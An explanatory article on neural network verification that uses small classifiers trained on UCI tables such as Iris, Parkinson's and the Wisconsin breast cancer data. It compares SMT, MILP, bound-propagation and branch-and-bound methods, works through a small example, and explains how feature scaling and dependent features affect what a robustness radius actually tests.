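# Small neural networks trained on UCI datasets as benchmarks for neural network verification

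## What a verifier checks, and why small tabular networks are used to test it

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given region, or to find an input in that region that violates it. Unlike testing, which runs the network on a finite list of inputs, a verifier reasons about all the inputs in the region at once. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces most of the interest in neural network verification to the car and aircraft industries, which require strong guarantees about a component before it is installed.

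Many people who build verifiers test them on small classifiers trained on tables from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets maintained by the University of California, Irvine. The Iris table holds four measurements for each of 150 flowers. The Parkinson's table holds 22 voice measures for each of 195 recordings, and the Wisconsin breast cancer tables describe cell samples using 9 or 30 features. A network trained on one of these tables may have only a few dozen neurons. Whether success on such a network is evidence that a verifier works well depends on what the verifier has to do.

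### The network and the query

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer takes the vector a that the previous layer produced, computes z = Wa + b from a matrix of weights W and a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to every entry of z. The usual activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer gives one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. (A softmax step often follows, which turns the scores into probabilities. It leaves their order alone, so a verifier that only cares about the winning class can ignore it.)

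ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and most verification methods exploit this. The activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on or off for a given input. Within one pattern, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs, and finding the smallest value of a linear function over a box is easy.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) writes the verification query as an implication: if the input x lies in a region C, then the output f(x) has the property P. The region is normally a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each feature. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) notes that these bounds are usually available because people commonly scale the inputs to a known interval before training. The property is some combination of linear inequalities between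 the output scores. A verifier can report that the property is proved, produce a counterexample, or answer "unknown" because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of proof is much harder to check from outside.

As Albarghouthi (2021) remarks in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does its job correctly. Likewise, for the tabular datasets, no formula identifies the voices of people with Parkinson's disease, and if one did, the network would be unnecessary. Researchers can therefore verify only partial properties, and they study robustness most because it makes sense for almost any classifier.

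*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines local robustness in terms of margins. For a data point x₀ of class c and a radius ε, the definition covers every input x in which no feature differs from its value in x₀ by more than ε. The margin at x for a rival class p is the score of c minus the score of p. The network is locally robust at x₀ if the smallest margin, over all rival classes and all these inputs, is greater than zero. Each rival class requires one minimisation, so a classifier for three species of iris needs two per flower, while a benign-or-malignant classifier needs only one per data point.

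Li and colleagues require the network to predict the true class everywhere in the box. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses another common version of robustness, which only requires the predicted class to stay the same. Under that version, a network can be robust around a patient it misdiagnoses.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query in its class. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement on all formal methods, but note that the proofs typically assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round their results.

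Completeness is computationally demanding. Incomplete methods can fail to certify many inputs that are robust, and, according to *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), only exact verifiers can give a conclusive answer for every input, given enough time. In practice, a complete verifier also returns "unknown" when a query exceeds its time limit, for example five minutes.

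### Families of tools

One family uses SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied. The user writes down the input box, the arithmetic of each layer and the *negation* of the property, and asks for values that satisfy all of it. Any such values are a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds. ReLUs make the problem difficult because each one adds an either-or to the formula. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It keeps a value for every variable even while some constraints fail, repairs the failures one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it too many times. Ehlers's tool, Planet, instead uses a logic solver to pick which neurons are on and off, and a linear program to check whether the choices made so far are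 still possible. If they are not, Planet looks for a small set of choices that contradict one another and rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, turns the query into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If earlier calculations show that a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the neuron is unstable, meaning it may be on for some inputs in the box and off for others. Bunel and colleagues describe the usual encoding, which adds one binary variable δ and replaces a = ReLU(z) with four linear constraints: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Setting δ to 0 forces a to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces a to equal z. A neuron that is always on or always off in the box needs no binary variable. A general-purpose solver then minimises the margin. A positive minimum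 proves the property and gives the amount by which it holds. If the minimum is negative, the solver also returns the input that attains it.

Bound propagation avoids splitting into cases. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. To get the lower bound of z, the tool multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of the neuron it comes from and each negative weight by the upper bound, then adds the bias. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, and the result is sound. But the method doesn't track how the neurons depend on one another, so the bounds get looser from layer to layer. More precise versions keep some of this dependence by tracking linear relations or more elaborate shapes (Albarghouthi's textbook covers zonotopes and polyhedra), but they are still incomplete in general.

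Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with case splitting. The tool computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If the bound is positive, the property holds and the tool stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem, either by dividing the box or by treating one neuron's on and off states as separate cases, and bounds each part separately. It discards a part once its lower bound is positive, and it stops if it finds an input with a negative margin. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both special cases of this scheme, which made it possible to compare their components. With better bounds and better splitting, they achieved a speed-up of almost two orders of magnitude over the earlier tools. In 2025, Manino and colleagues described branch and bound with optimisable linear bounds as the most effective method available.

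### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to see these methods disagree. Let x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which is the box of radius 0.1 around the point (0.5, 0.5), and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

m = h₂ − 2h₁

Here m is the margin of the predicted class over the only other class. At the centre of the box, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.5, so m is 0.5. The query is whether m stays positive throughout the box.

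Interval arithmetic first bounds the inputs of the two neurons. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The quantity x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the second neuron is always on and h₂ has those same bounds. Combining the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁ gives the worst case for the margin, m ≥ 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1. This negative bound does not prove the property, but it is not a counterexample either, because no single input produces both extremes. h₂ reaches 0.3 only when both inputs are 0.4, and h₁ reaches 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.6.

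Only the first neuron is unstable, so an exact method has two cases to consider. The margin is linear in each case.

| Case | Part of the box | Margin | Smallest value | Reached at (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ off | x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | 0.3 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| h₁ on | x₁ ≥ x₂ | −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.6, 0.4) |

The smaller of the two minima is 0.1, so the margin is positive everywhere, which proves the property. A MILP solver would find the same minimum using one binary variable, whose two values correspond to the two rows of the table.

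A tool that approximates the ReLU closely enough can sometimes settle a query without splitting. When a neuron is unstable, Reluplex's relaxation only caps its output at the largest possible value, here h₁ ≤ 0.2, and the bound on the margin stays at −0.1. Planet instead bounds the ReLU from above with a slanted line, which for l = −0.2 and u = 0.2 is h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this into the margin gives m ≥ 2x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1 anywhere in the box. This settles the query without a case split, and 0.1 is also the exact minimum. The bound is unlikely to be exact in a network with several layers, where each approximation feeds the next.

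For a general radius ε around the same centre, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 6ε, while the true minimum is 0.5 − 4ε. Interval arithmetic therefore proves robustness only for radii below about 0.083, although the network is robust for all radii below 0.125. If the radius is 0.1 again but the weight on h₁ changes from −2 to −3, the margin at (0.6, 0.4) becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the exact method returns this point as a real counterexample. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.3, which is again inconclusive, so on its own it cannot distinguish the robust network from the non-robust one.

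### From three neurons to a million

In the example, one unstable neuron created two cases. In the worst case, each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases (the general problem is NP-complete). Early tools encountered this growth almost immediately.

Sources disagree about who developed the first verification method. Bunel and colleagues credit Zakrzewski, whose method handled simple networks with one hidden layer. Urban and Miné credit Pulina and Tacchella, whose 2010 work checked that a network's output stayed within safe limits. Pulina and Tacchella approximated the smooth sigmoid function in their networks with short straight pieces so that an SMT solver could handle it. The network in their case study had three hidden neurons, and making the approximation ten times more precise made the formula a hundred times larger. In a follow-up comparing several SMT solvers, they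 reached networks of up to 20 hidden neurons. According to Ehlers, Scheibler and colleagues extended a leading solver for a pendulum-control problem five years after the 2010 paper and still struggled with 26 nodes.

Reluplex extended verification to larger networks in 2017. Katz and colleagues applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) lists these networks with 5 inputs and six layers of 50 hidden units, 300 in total (Urban and Miné give 300 per layer, which looks like a mistake). The proofs took several hours, and one took more than two days. Planet, also from 2017, handled a digit classifier with over a thousand neurons but timed out after four hours on the difficult properties. By 2019, Reluplex's successor, Marabou, could solve each ACAS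 Xu benchmark within an hour. Manino and colleagues report that the best verifiers can now check robustness on networks with more than a million neurons.

A network of 20 or 30 neurons was once close to the largest that a verifier could handle, but it is now well within the reach of a leading verifier. The usual test networks have grown too. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes two image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, as the standard benchmarks, and its networks include one with 3,172 activations. Papers that still use Iris or a medical table therefore need a reason other than the limits of verifiers.

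### Why researchers still choose small UCI networks

Authors seldom explain why they test verifiers on small tabular networks. Most describe the dataset in a sentence or two and go on to the results. Two practical advantages are probably too obvious to mention: the data are free to download, and the networks train in seconds on an ordinary computer.

Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020), in *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, explain why they used a small table. They write that their method would work for any ReLU classifier, so "our choice of the dataset is guided by computational costs and interpretability". They chose a diabetes table with 768 rows and trained a network with hidden layers of 12 and 10 neurons on it. They do not say where the table comes from, but it is of the same kind as the UCI tables.

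Small networks make it practical to run a verifier many times. The team's network had 22 hidden neurons, which allow about 4.2 million activation patterns, but the training data fell into only 127 of them. The team could therefore run both its own method and the one it wanted to beat from a starting point in each of those 127 patterns, at several settings. It also trained a digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons, but calls to the verifier took so much computation that it compared the methods on only two images. The comparison on 127 starting points is much stronger evidence, even if the smaller network is less interesting.

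Interpretability matters because the method returns a region of inputs where the network's answer is guaranteed. For the diabetes dataset, this region is a set of conditions on features such as glucose, blood pressure and skin thickness, which a doctor could read and object to. The same kind of region for an image of a digit would be a list of conditions on 784 pixels.

A new method can also depend on the number of inputs being small. Li and colleagues built a solver that proposes combinations of on and off neurons and learns from the impossible ones. They proved that, once the states of the earlier layers are fixed, any contradiction within a layer can be explained using at most one more neuron than the network has inputs. They tested the solver on a network with 24 hidden neurons trained on the UCI Banknote Authentication data. That table has four inputs, so five neurons always suffice,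 and the solver ran about 13 times faster than with standard cuts. For a 784-pixel image, the limit is 785 neurons, which is more than either hidden layer of the paper's digit network contains, so the theorem still holds but the limit has no effect. The Banknote result is good evidence for the method on tables but much weaker evidence for it on images.

Researchers also train networks this small on UCI data when they have no verifier to accommodate. *Gaining Outlier Resistance with Progressive Quantiles* (2021), a statistics paper unrelated to verification, uses a network with two dense layers of 22 and 12 nodes for the Parkinson's data. The network misclassified 9.1% of the test recordings, compared with 17.9% for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. The test set was 40% of 195 recordings, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight, but 34 hidden neurons seem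 sensible for a dataset like this.

Perhaps the best scientific reason to use a small network is that the right answer is available for comparison. Li and colleagues tested whether verification could be done on an Ising machine, which is special hardware that searches for the lowest-energy setting of many two-valued "spins". Errors could enter both in the translation of the query and in the search, so they compared the machine with an exact MILP solver on an Iris network. Both methods found 0, 0, 0, 2, 6 and 12 vulnerable samples among 100 test samples as the radius grew from 0.1 to 0.6. For a sigmoid version of the network, the counts differed once, 52 against 53. The Ising machine took between about 2 and 12 milliseconds, while the MILP solver needed at most 1.23, so the experiment supports the correctness of the translation but not the usefulness of the hardware.

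There are other ways to obtain known answers. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) includes a tiny hand-made network whose function its authors worked out on paper. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 verification problems with verdicts known in advance, 450 safe and 462 unsafe, to test general software verifiers on neural network code. On average the tools were right on 11% of the problems and wrong on 3%, and the wrong verdicts could be counted only because the correct ones were known. Manino and colleagues also included very easy problems so that any small improvement in a tool would show up as a few more solved.

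However, an easy problem can fail to separate good methods from ordinary ones, and results on Iris have been mixed. In *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021), an Iris network with one hidden layer was enough to show a difference. Of the convex methods tried, only the new way of splitting the problem certified the network, and it did so at every input tested. In *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), the existing method was already sufficient when the Iris network was small, and the comparison became informative only with more hidden layers.

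Much of the remaining reason for using small networks is that solvers and hardware are limited. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes exact methods as "fundamentally limited to small networks". That now seems too strong for the best tools on robustness queries, but it is still true of many newer or more demanding approaches. The Ising machine needed between 198 and 338 spins on average for the small Iris network with ReLUs, and deeper networks exceeded its capacity unless the problem was split up. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), which deals with networks that run in reduced precision, uses an Iris classifier with a single hidden layer of seven neurons.

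The need for small networks is even greater when a method has to call the verifier repeatedly. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest set of neuron states that guarantees a given answer. Its most thorough search procedures can't be run on large models because of the limits of current verifiers, so its first experiment uses a Wisconsin breast cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons.

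The same paper presents the classifier as an example of "decision-critical tasks in cancer diagnosis". This medical motivation is common with the UCI tables, and it is partly reasonable, since a small error in one measurement should not change a diagnosis. But the network classified only 95.61% of the test cases correctly, and a robustness proof does not correct its errors on the other 4.39%, which may well be a larger worry for a patient.

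## The datasets: number of inputs, units and scaling

A robustness proof for a breast cancer classifier covers every change of up to ε in each input. A change of that size could be as small as a measurement error or as large as the difference between two patients, depending on what the inputs measure and how the researchers rescaled them before training. Papers do not always report both.

### The four tables

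| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | Units | Raw values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 flowers | 4, continuous | 3 species, 50 flowers each | centimetres | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| Parkinson's | 195 recordings of 31 people | 22, continuous | Parkinson's (23 people), healthy (8 people) | hertz, seconds, decibels, ratios and others | −6.2 to 157.3 in ten sample records |
| Wisconsin Original | 699 cases | 9, integer | benign (458), malignant (241) | scores | 1 to 10 |
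| Wisconsin Diagnostic | 569 cases | 30, continuous | benign (357), malignant (212) | none listed | from 0.053–0.163 (mean smoothness) to 143.5–2,501 (mean area) |

R. A. Fisher published the iris measurements in 1936. The UCI copy's description file, *Iris Plants Database* (Fisher, 1988), gives the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each feature, which are enough to convert a radius from one scale to another. It also gives each feature's correlation with the species, which is about 0.95 for petal length and 0.96 for petal width, but −0.42 for sepal width. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Iris* page, this is "an exceedingly simple domain", and a linear boundary separates one of the species from the other two. Two of the 150 records, numbers 35 and 38, differ from Fisher's article, so a robustness result for either flower can depend on which copy of the data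 a paper used.

The Parkinson's dataset contains about six recordings per person, according to its UCI Machine Learning Repository page, *Oxford Parkinson's Disease Detection Dataset* (2008). A random split of the 195 recordings will usually put the same person's voice in both the training and test sets. Of the 22 features, five measure jitter (variation in pitch) and six measure shimmer (variation in loudness). The rest include the average, highest and lowest pitch and several measures of noise and irregularity.

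Chandrashekar (2014), in *Mathematically Modeling the GPe/STN Neuronal Cluster to Account for Parkinsonian Tremor*, trained a diagnostic network on this table but reports 197 recordings instead of 195. The table's entry on OpenML, another public archive of datasets, also lists 195 (Little, in *parkinsons*). Chandrashekar prints ten rows of the file as if they came from ten patients, but the identifiers show that six are recordings of one person and four are of another.

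These ten rows also show that the label "Jitter(%)" is misleading, because the column contains fractions, not percentages. In the first row, the value in this column is 0.00784, the average pitch is 119.992 Hz, and the absolute jitter is 0.00007 seconds. One cycle at that pitch lasts 0.00833 seconds, and 0.00784 times 0.00833 is 0.000065, which rounds to the absolute jitter in the file. The jitter of this voice is therefore 0.784%. Anyone who trusts the label when setting a radius in raw units will be wrong by a factor of 100.

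The Wisconsin Original table is older, with cases that the physician William Wolberg reported in batches between 1989 and 1991. Each case has nine scores for properties such as clump thickness and the uniformity of cell size. Yang, Zhang and Liu (2015) explain in *Robustness of classification ability of spiking neural networks* that a higher score means a greater likelihood of malignancy. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page, *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992), lists missing values in one feature, bare nuclei. KEEL's copy, *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original) data set*, has 683 complete records, which leaves 16 incomplete. A researcher has to drop these or fill the gaps, and filling them with the column's average will probably put a fractional score into a table of integers. The class counts above come from a copy of the documentation at Georgia Tech.

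Software computed the Wisconsin Diagnostic features from digital images of cells taken from a breast mass with a fine needle. It took ten measures of each cell nucleus, including radius, perimeter, area and smoothness. The table has 30 features because it records three statistics for each measure: the mean over the nuclei in the image, the standard error, and the "worst" value, according to scikit-learn's documentation, *Breast cancer wisconsin (diagnostic) dataset*. The ranges in this section are for the means and come from SCI2S's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic) data set*.

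The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) page defines compactness as perimeter² / area − 1, which does not match the range in the table. A circle has the lowest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area, 4π, so compactness under this definition could never fall below about 11.6, but the mean values in the table run from 0.019 to 0.345. The software probably also divided the ratio by 4π before subtracting 1, which would give a circle a compactness of zero. This makes no difference to a network, but it matters to anyone who wants to encode in a verifier how the features depend on each other.

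Sources also count features differently. The University of Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)* file lists 32 attributes because it includes the patient's ID and the diagnosis, neither of which should be an input. A network can also have many more inputs than the dataset has features. Yang and colleagues used a spiking neural network, in which neurons communicate through timed pulses, and spread each iris measurement over 12 input neurons. This gave 48 input neurons for four features, plus one neuron that set a threshold.

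### Which breast cancer dataset?

UCI also holds a table called "Breast Cancer", from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. It contains different data from Wisconsin Original, but both have nine features and two classes, so a network's input size does not show which table it was trained on. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer* page lists 286 patients, with categories such as age group, menopausal status and the affected quadrant of the breast. The classes are whether the cancer came back (85 patients) or did not (201).

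A paper that only says "breast cancer" could mean the Ljubljana, Wisconsin Original or Wisconsin Diagnostic dataset. On OpenML, "breast-cancer" is the Ljubljana table (Schlimmer, Zwitter and colleagues, 2014, *breast-cancer*). Wisconsin Original is "breast-w" there, according to a note in the entry for the Diagnostic table (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1995, *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic) Data Set (WDBC)*). In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the function *sklearn.datasets.load_breast_cancer* loads Wisconsin Diagnostic.

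Even the archives mix up these datasets. OpenML's entry for Wisconsin Original (Wolberg, 1995, *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original) Data Set*) carries the Diagnostic table's description, of features computed from a digitised image. UCI's page for Wisconsin Original offers the Diagnostic data file for download alongside the correct one. It also offers the file for another Wisconsin table, *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Prognostic)* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1995), whose classes are again recurrence and non-recurrence.

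For example, *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) lists a dataset as "breast-cancer (9)" without specifying which one it is. According to the paper, its 12 datasets have between 156 and 691 records. This rules out the full Wisconsin Original table, which has 699 records, but not its subset of 683 records with no missing values. Given the name, the Ljubljana table seems more likely.

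If the network was trained on the Ljubljana dataset, it may have far more than nine inputs. Carvalho and colleagues used one-hot encoding for categorical features, which replaces a feature with one input per category and sets the input for the patient's category to 1 and the others to 0. The nine Ljubljana features have 51 categories in total, so encoding them all would produce 51 inputs. Comparing one verifier's time on that network with another's on a nine-input Wisconsin network would then be weak evidence of which verifier is faster.

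(The Parkinson's table has a near-namesake too. UCI's *Parkinson's Disease Classification* is a separate table from Istanbul, with 188 patients and 64 healthy people.)

### What a radius of 0.05 allows

Researchers rarely want to use one radius for all features in raw units. In the Diagnostic table, a raw change of 0.05 in each direction covers up to 91% of the range of mean smoothness, but only about one part in 47,000 of the range of mean area in either direction. Rescaling makes the features comparable, and the two usual methods are

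min–max scaling: x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

standardisation: z = (x − mean) / (standard deviation)

Min–max scaling and standardisation both divide by a constant, so a radius is easy to convert back to raw units. A radius of ε allows a raw change of ε × (max − min) under min–max scaling and ε × (standard deviation) under standardisation. For ε = 0.05 on Iris, the two methods allow the following changes in either direction.

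| Feature | Range (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Change allowed after min–max scaling (cm) | Change allowed after standardisation (cm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 4.3–7.9 | 0.83 | 0.180 | 0.042 | 4.3 |
| Sepal width | 2.0–4.4 | 0.43 | 0.120 | 0.022 | 5.6 |
| Petal length | 1.0–6.9 | 1.76 | 0.295 | 0.088 | 3.4 |
| Petal width | 0.1–2.5 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 3.2 |

Standardisation thus allows between about a third and a sixth of the change that min–max scaling does. Because the box has four dimensions, these differences multiply, and the standardised box has about 1/256 of the volume of the min–max box. The dataset records measurements to the nearest 0.1 cm, and every change in the standardised column is smaller than that. The standardised box therefore contains no other combination of measurements that the dataset could record, while the min–max box around a typical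 flower contains 135, including the original. Two papers could both report robustness at ε = 0.05 on Iris and have tested very different claims.

The ratio between a min–max radius and a radius in standard deviations differs by feature. A min–max radius of 0.05 corresponds to 0.22, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.16 standard deviations for the four features in order. A box with equal sides on one scale therefore has unequal sides on the other. A verifier can handle the unequal box because it takes separate lower and upper bounds for each feature, but a paper would need to report more than one ε to specify the box on that scale.

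The problem is more obvious at larger radii. With min–max scaling, the centre of the input space is 0.5 for every feature, and a box of radius 0.5 around it covers the entire space. A network could only be robust there if it gave the same answer for every flower. Around any other point, a radius of 0.5 still covers at least half the range of each feature, and a radius of 1 covers the whole space. After standardisation, a radius of 0.5 is half a standard deviation, or 0.415 cm of sepal length. That is a substantial change, but the box covers at most 23% of the range of sepal length. The radii of 0.1 to 0.6 in the Ising-machine experiment on Iris are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scaling.

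Smaller scaling choices also affect what a given ε means. The target interval need not be [0, 1]. Yang and colleagues scaled the inputs of one of their networks to between 0 and 6 milliseconds, where a radius of 0.05 would be less than 1% of the range. A researcher may also compute the minimum and maximum from the training data alone. If the longest sepal in the training set were 7.7 cm, a test flower with a 7.9 cm sepal would have a scaled value of 1.06, outside the supposed input space, and ε = 0.05 would allow a change of 0.17 cm instead of 0.18 cm.

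Researchers can avoid most of this ambiguity by building the scaling into the network's first layer. A neuron with weight w on a standardised feature computes the same result from the raw feature if its weight is changed to w / (standard deviation) and its bias is reduced by w × mean / (standard deviation). Researchers can then give the radius in centimetres, separately for each feature, and choose a value with a physical meaning. For Iris, a natural choice would be 0.05 cm, the largest error from rounding to the nearest millimetre.

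### Inputs that no record could have

An input box treats features as continuous and independent. Features in these datasets are generally neither, so the box includes inputs that the data could never contain. In Iris, for example, the smallest petal width is 0.1 cm. A radius of 0.05 after min–max scaling allows a change of 0.12 cm, so the box around a flower with that petal width includes widths down to −0.02 cm. Clipping the box to the smallest and largest recorded values removes the negative widths, but other impossible inputs are harder to remove.

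Integer features are the clearest case. Min–max scaling maps the Wisconsin Original scores from 1 to 10 onto 0, 1/9, 2/9, ..., 1. Neighbouring scores are 1/9, or about 0.111, apart, so a box with a smaller radius around a record contains no other possible record. At ε = 0.05, the verifier checks clump thicknesses between 4.55 and 5.45 for a patient whose score is 5. Any counterexample must include a fractional score, which the scoring scheme doesn't allow. A proof is equally uninformative about possible records, because the only one in the box is the centre, which the network always classifies the same way. A score of 4.6 might have some meaning if the scores are rounded judgements of a continuous quality, but the network in use would still receive only whole numbers.

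Even with larger radii, the box contains few enough possible records to check one by one. If each of the nine scores can change by at most one, there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 records, and if each can change by at most two, there are at most 5⁹, just under two million. An ordinary computer can quickly run a network with a few dozen neurons on every record and get an exact answer without a verifier. Verification over the continuous box is a reasonable test of the verifier, but checking the records is a more direct way to learn about the patients.

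Dependent features cause a similar problem in the Parkinson's data. In all ten rows that Chandrashekar prints, Jitter:DDP equals three times RAP, and Shimmer:DDA equals three times Shimmer:APQ3, to within 0.00001. The same multiples appear in Chandrashekar's analysis of a separate recording with the speech program Praat, so they come from how these measures are defined. Min–max scaling removes the factor of three, so the network receives practically the same number twice for each pair. The input box contains the whole square of possible values for each pair, although real recordings lie only on its diagonal.

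Suppose r and d are the scaled values of RAP and DDP, and the margin of the predicted class near some recording is

m = 0.1 + 3(r − d)

For any real voice, r equals d and the margin is 0.1. In a box of radius 0.05, however, r can fall by 0.05 while d rises by 0.05, which lowers the margin to 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. A complete verifier would correctly report a counterexample that no voice could produce. Training does little to prevent this. Because the two inputs are almost identical in the data, each gradient step changes their weights in a first-layer neuron by almost the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays close to its random starting value unless the training method also shrinks the weights.

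Among the voice measures, absolute jitter also equals relative jitter divided by average pitch in all ten rows, up to rounding. The lowest pitch in a recording cannot exceed the average. One of the printed recordings has a lowest pitch of 91.226 Hz and an average of 95.056 Hz, so a box that lets each value change by up to 2 Hz includes impossible inputs, in which the lowest pitch is above the average.

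In the Wisconsin Diagnostic table, the radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus are geometrically related. A perfectly round nucleus with a radius of 14 has a perimeter of 88 and an area of 616. A perturbation radius of 0.05 on the min–max scaled inputs allows the perimeter to fall to 80.7 while the area rises to 734, but a perimeter of 80.7 can enclose an area of at most about 519. Because the table records averages over many nuclei, a record could still contain this combination, but only if the perimeters had a standard deviation of at least 52 around their average of 80.7.

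One-hot inputs depend on each other because exactly one input in each group should be 1. A box of radius 0.3 around a premenopausal patient in the Ljubljana dataset breaks this rule, since it includes points where the premenopausal input is 0.7 and the postmenopausal input is 0.3.

A proof that a property holds for every input in the box also covers every possible record in the box, because those records are a subset of the inputs. But a counterexample may be an input that could never occur in real data. The number of samples that a complete verifier proves robust is therefore a lower bound on the number that are robust against possible changes, and the number it finds vulnerable is an upper bound on the number that are vulnerable to such changes. A high rate of vulnerability on the Parkinson's data could partly reflect counterexamples in which r and d disagree.

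How often this happens on the UCI tables is unclear, but *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, measures a related problem on images. They looked for counterexamples that a human expert would not count as errors, such as a 0 altered until it really does resemble a 6. They ran αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, on networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, and inspected the results for one network of each kind by hand. By their counts, 79 of 695 counterexamples for the digit network (about 11%) and 35 of 615 for the photograph network (just under 6%) were of this type. Their text gives 12.86% for the digit network, which does not match the counts. The parallel with the UCI tables is loose, because these images were at least possible inputs. Their remedy, which carries over better, was to change the query so that the verifier searched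 only for counterexamples that would count as real errors.

For a table, the corresponding change is to add the known relations to the query. SMT and MILP tools can easily handle the constraint that DDP lies within 0.00002 of three times RAP (the margin allows for rounding), or that the lowest pitch is at most the average. The researcher could also merge each duplicated pair into one input before training, which would reduce the inputs from 22 to 20. Linear constraints can't exactly express relations that involve products, like those for absolute jitter or for perimeter and area, so the query would need to approximate them.

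Impossible counterexamples still have some value, because classifiers do sometimes receive impossible data. The Wisconsin Original table once contained scores of 0 on a scale that starts at 1. Its maintainers replaced zeros in two records in January 1991, and in November of that year they changed two more zeros to 1 and removed a record whose cell-size score was 0. A network that changes its diagnosis in response to such an entry has a real weakness. But a small radius is a poor way to test how a network handles faulty data, because typing 10 instead of 1 moves a feature across its entire range.

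### Leaving integers as integers

Carvalho and colleagues propose a preprocessing rule for tables with mixed feature types. They scale continuous features to [0, 1] and one-hot encode categorical ones. They leave integer features unscaled because, they argue, scaling would make them continuous, which could compromise the method's formal guarantees. As far as they know, no earlier work had preprocessed features this way.

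The method searches for explanations, meaning sets of features whose values alone guarantee the network's prediction. To test whether a feature is needed, it lets that feature take any value in its range and uses a MILP solver to check whether the prediction can change. This query has no ε, so the scaling does not affect how far a feature may move. The result depends on which values within the range count as possible.

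The rule is sensible, but whether a feature is continuous depends on whether the solver treats it as a whole-number variable, not on scaling. The scaled values 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on are as separate as the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Carvalho and colleagues' own formal definition gives every feature an interval of real numbers as its domain, so even an unscaled score can be 4.6. A researcher who wants scaled inputs can declare a whole-number variable s between 1 and 10 and add the equation x′ = (s − 1)/9. The unscaled version is simpler and avoids rounding fractions such as 1/9, which a computer cannot store exactly.

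Treating integers as continuous is also less harmful than the stated reason suggests. The solver then checks more inputs than can occur, so an explanation that passes the test is still correct for every possible input. But the explanation may not be minimal, since the solver might keep a feature only because of a fractional score that no patient has.

The rule complicates local robustness. A network trained this way has some inputs between 0 and 1 and others on ranges such as 1 to 10, so a single ε does not mean the same thing for every input. A radius of 0.5 would cover at least half the range of each continuous feature but would not reach the next value of an integer feature. A robustness study that follows the rule should therefore set a separate limit for the integer features, in whole steps.

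## How the numbers of inputs and neurons set the cost of an exact answer

If every hidden neuron is unstable, a verifier may have to check up to 2²⁰ cases (about a million) for a network with 20 hidden neurons, and up to about 10¹⁵ for one with 50. But many of these cases are impossible. How many depends partly on the number of inputs, which ranges from 4 to 30 in the UCI tables.

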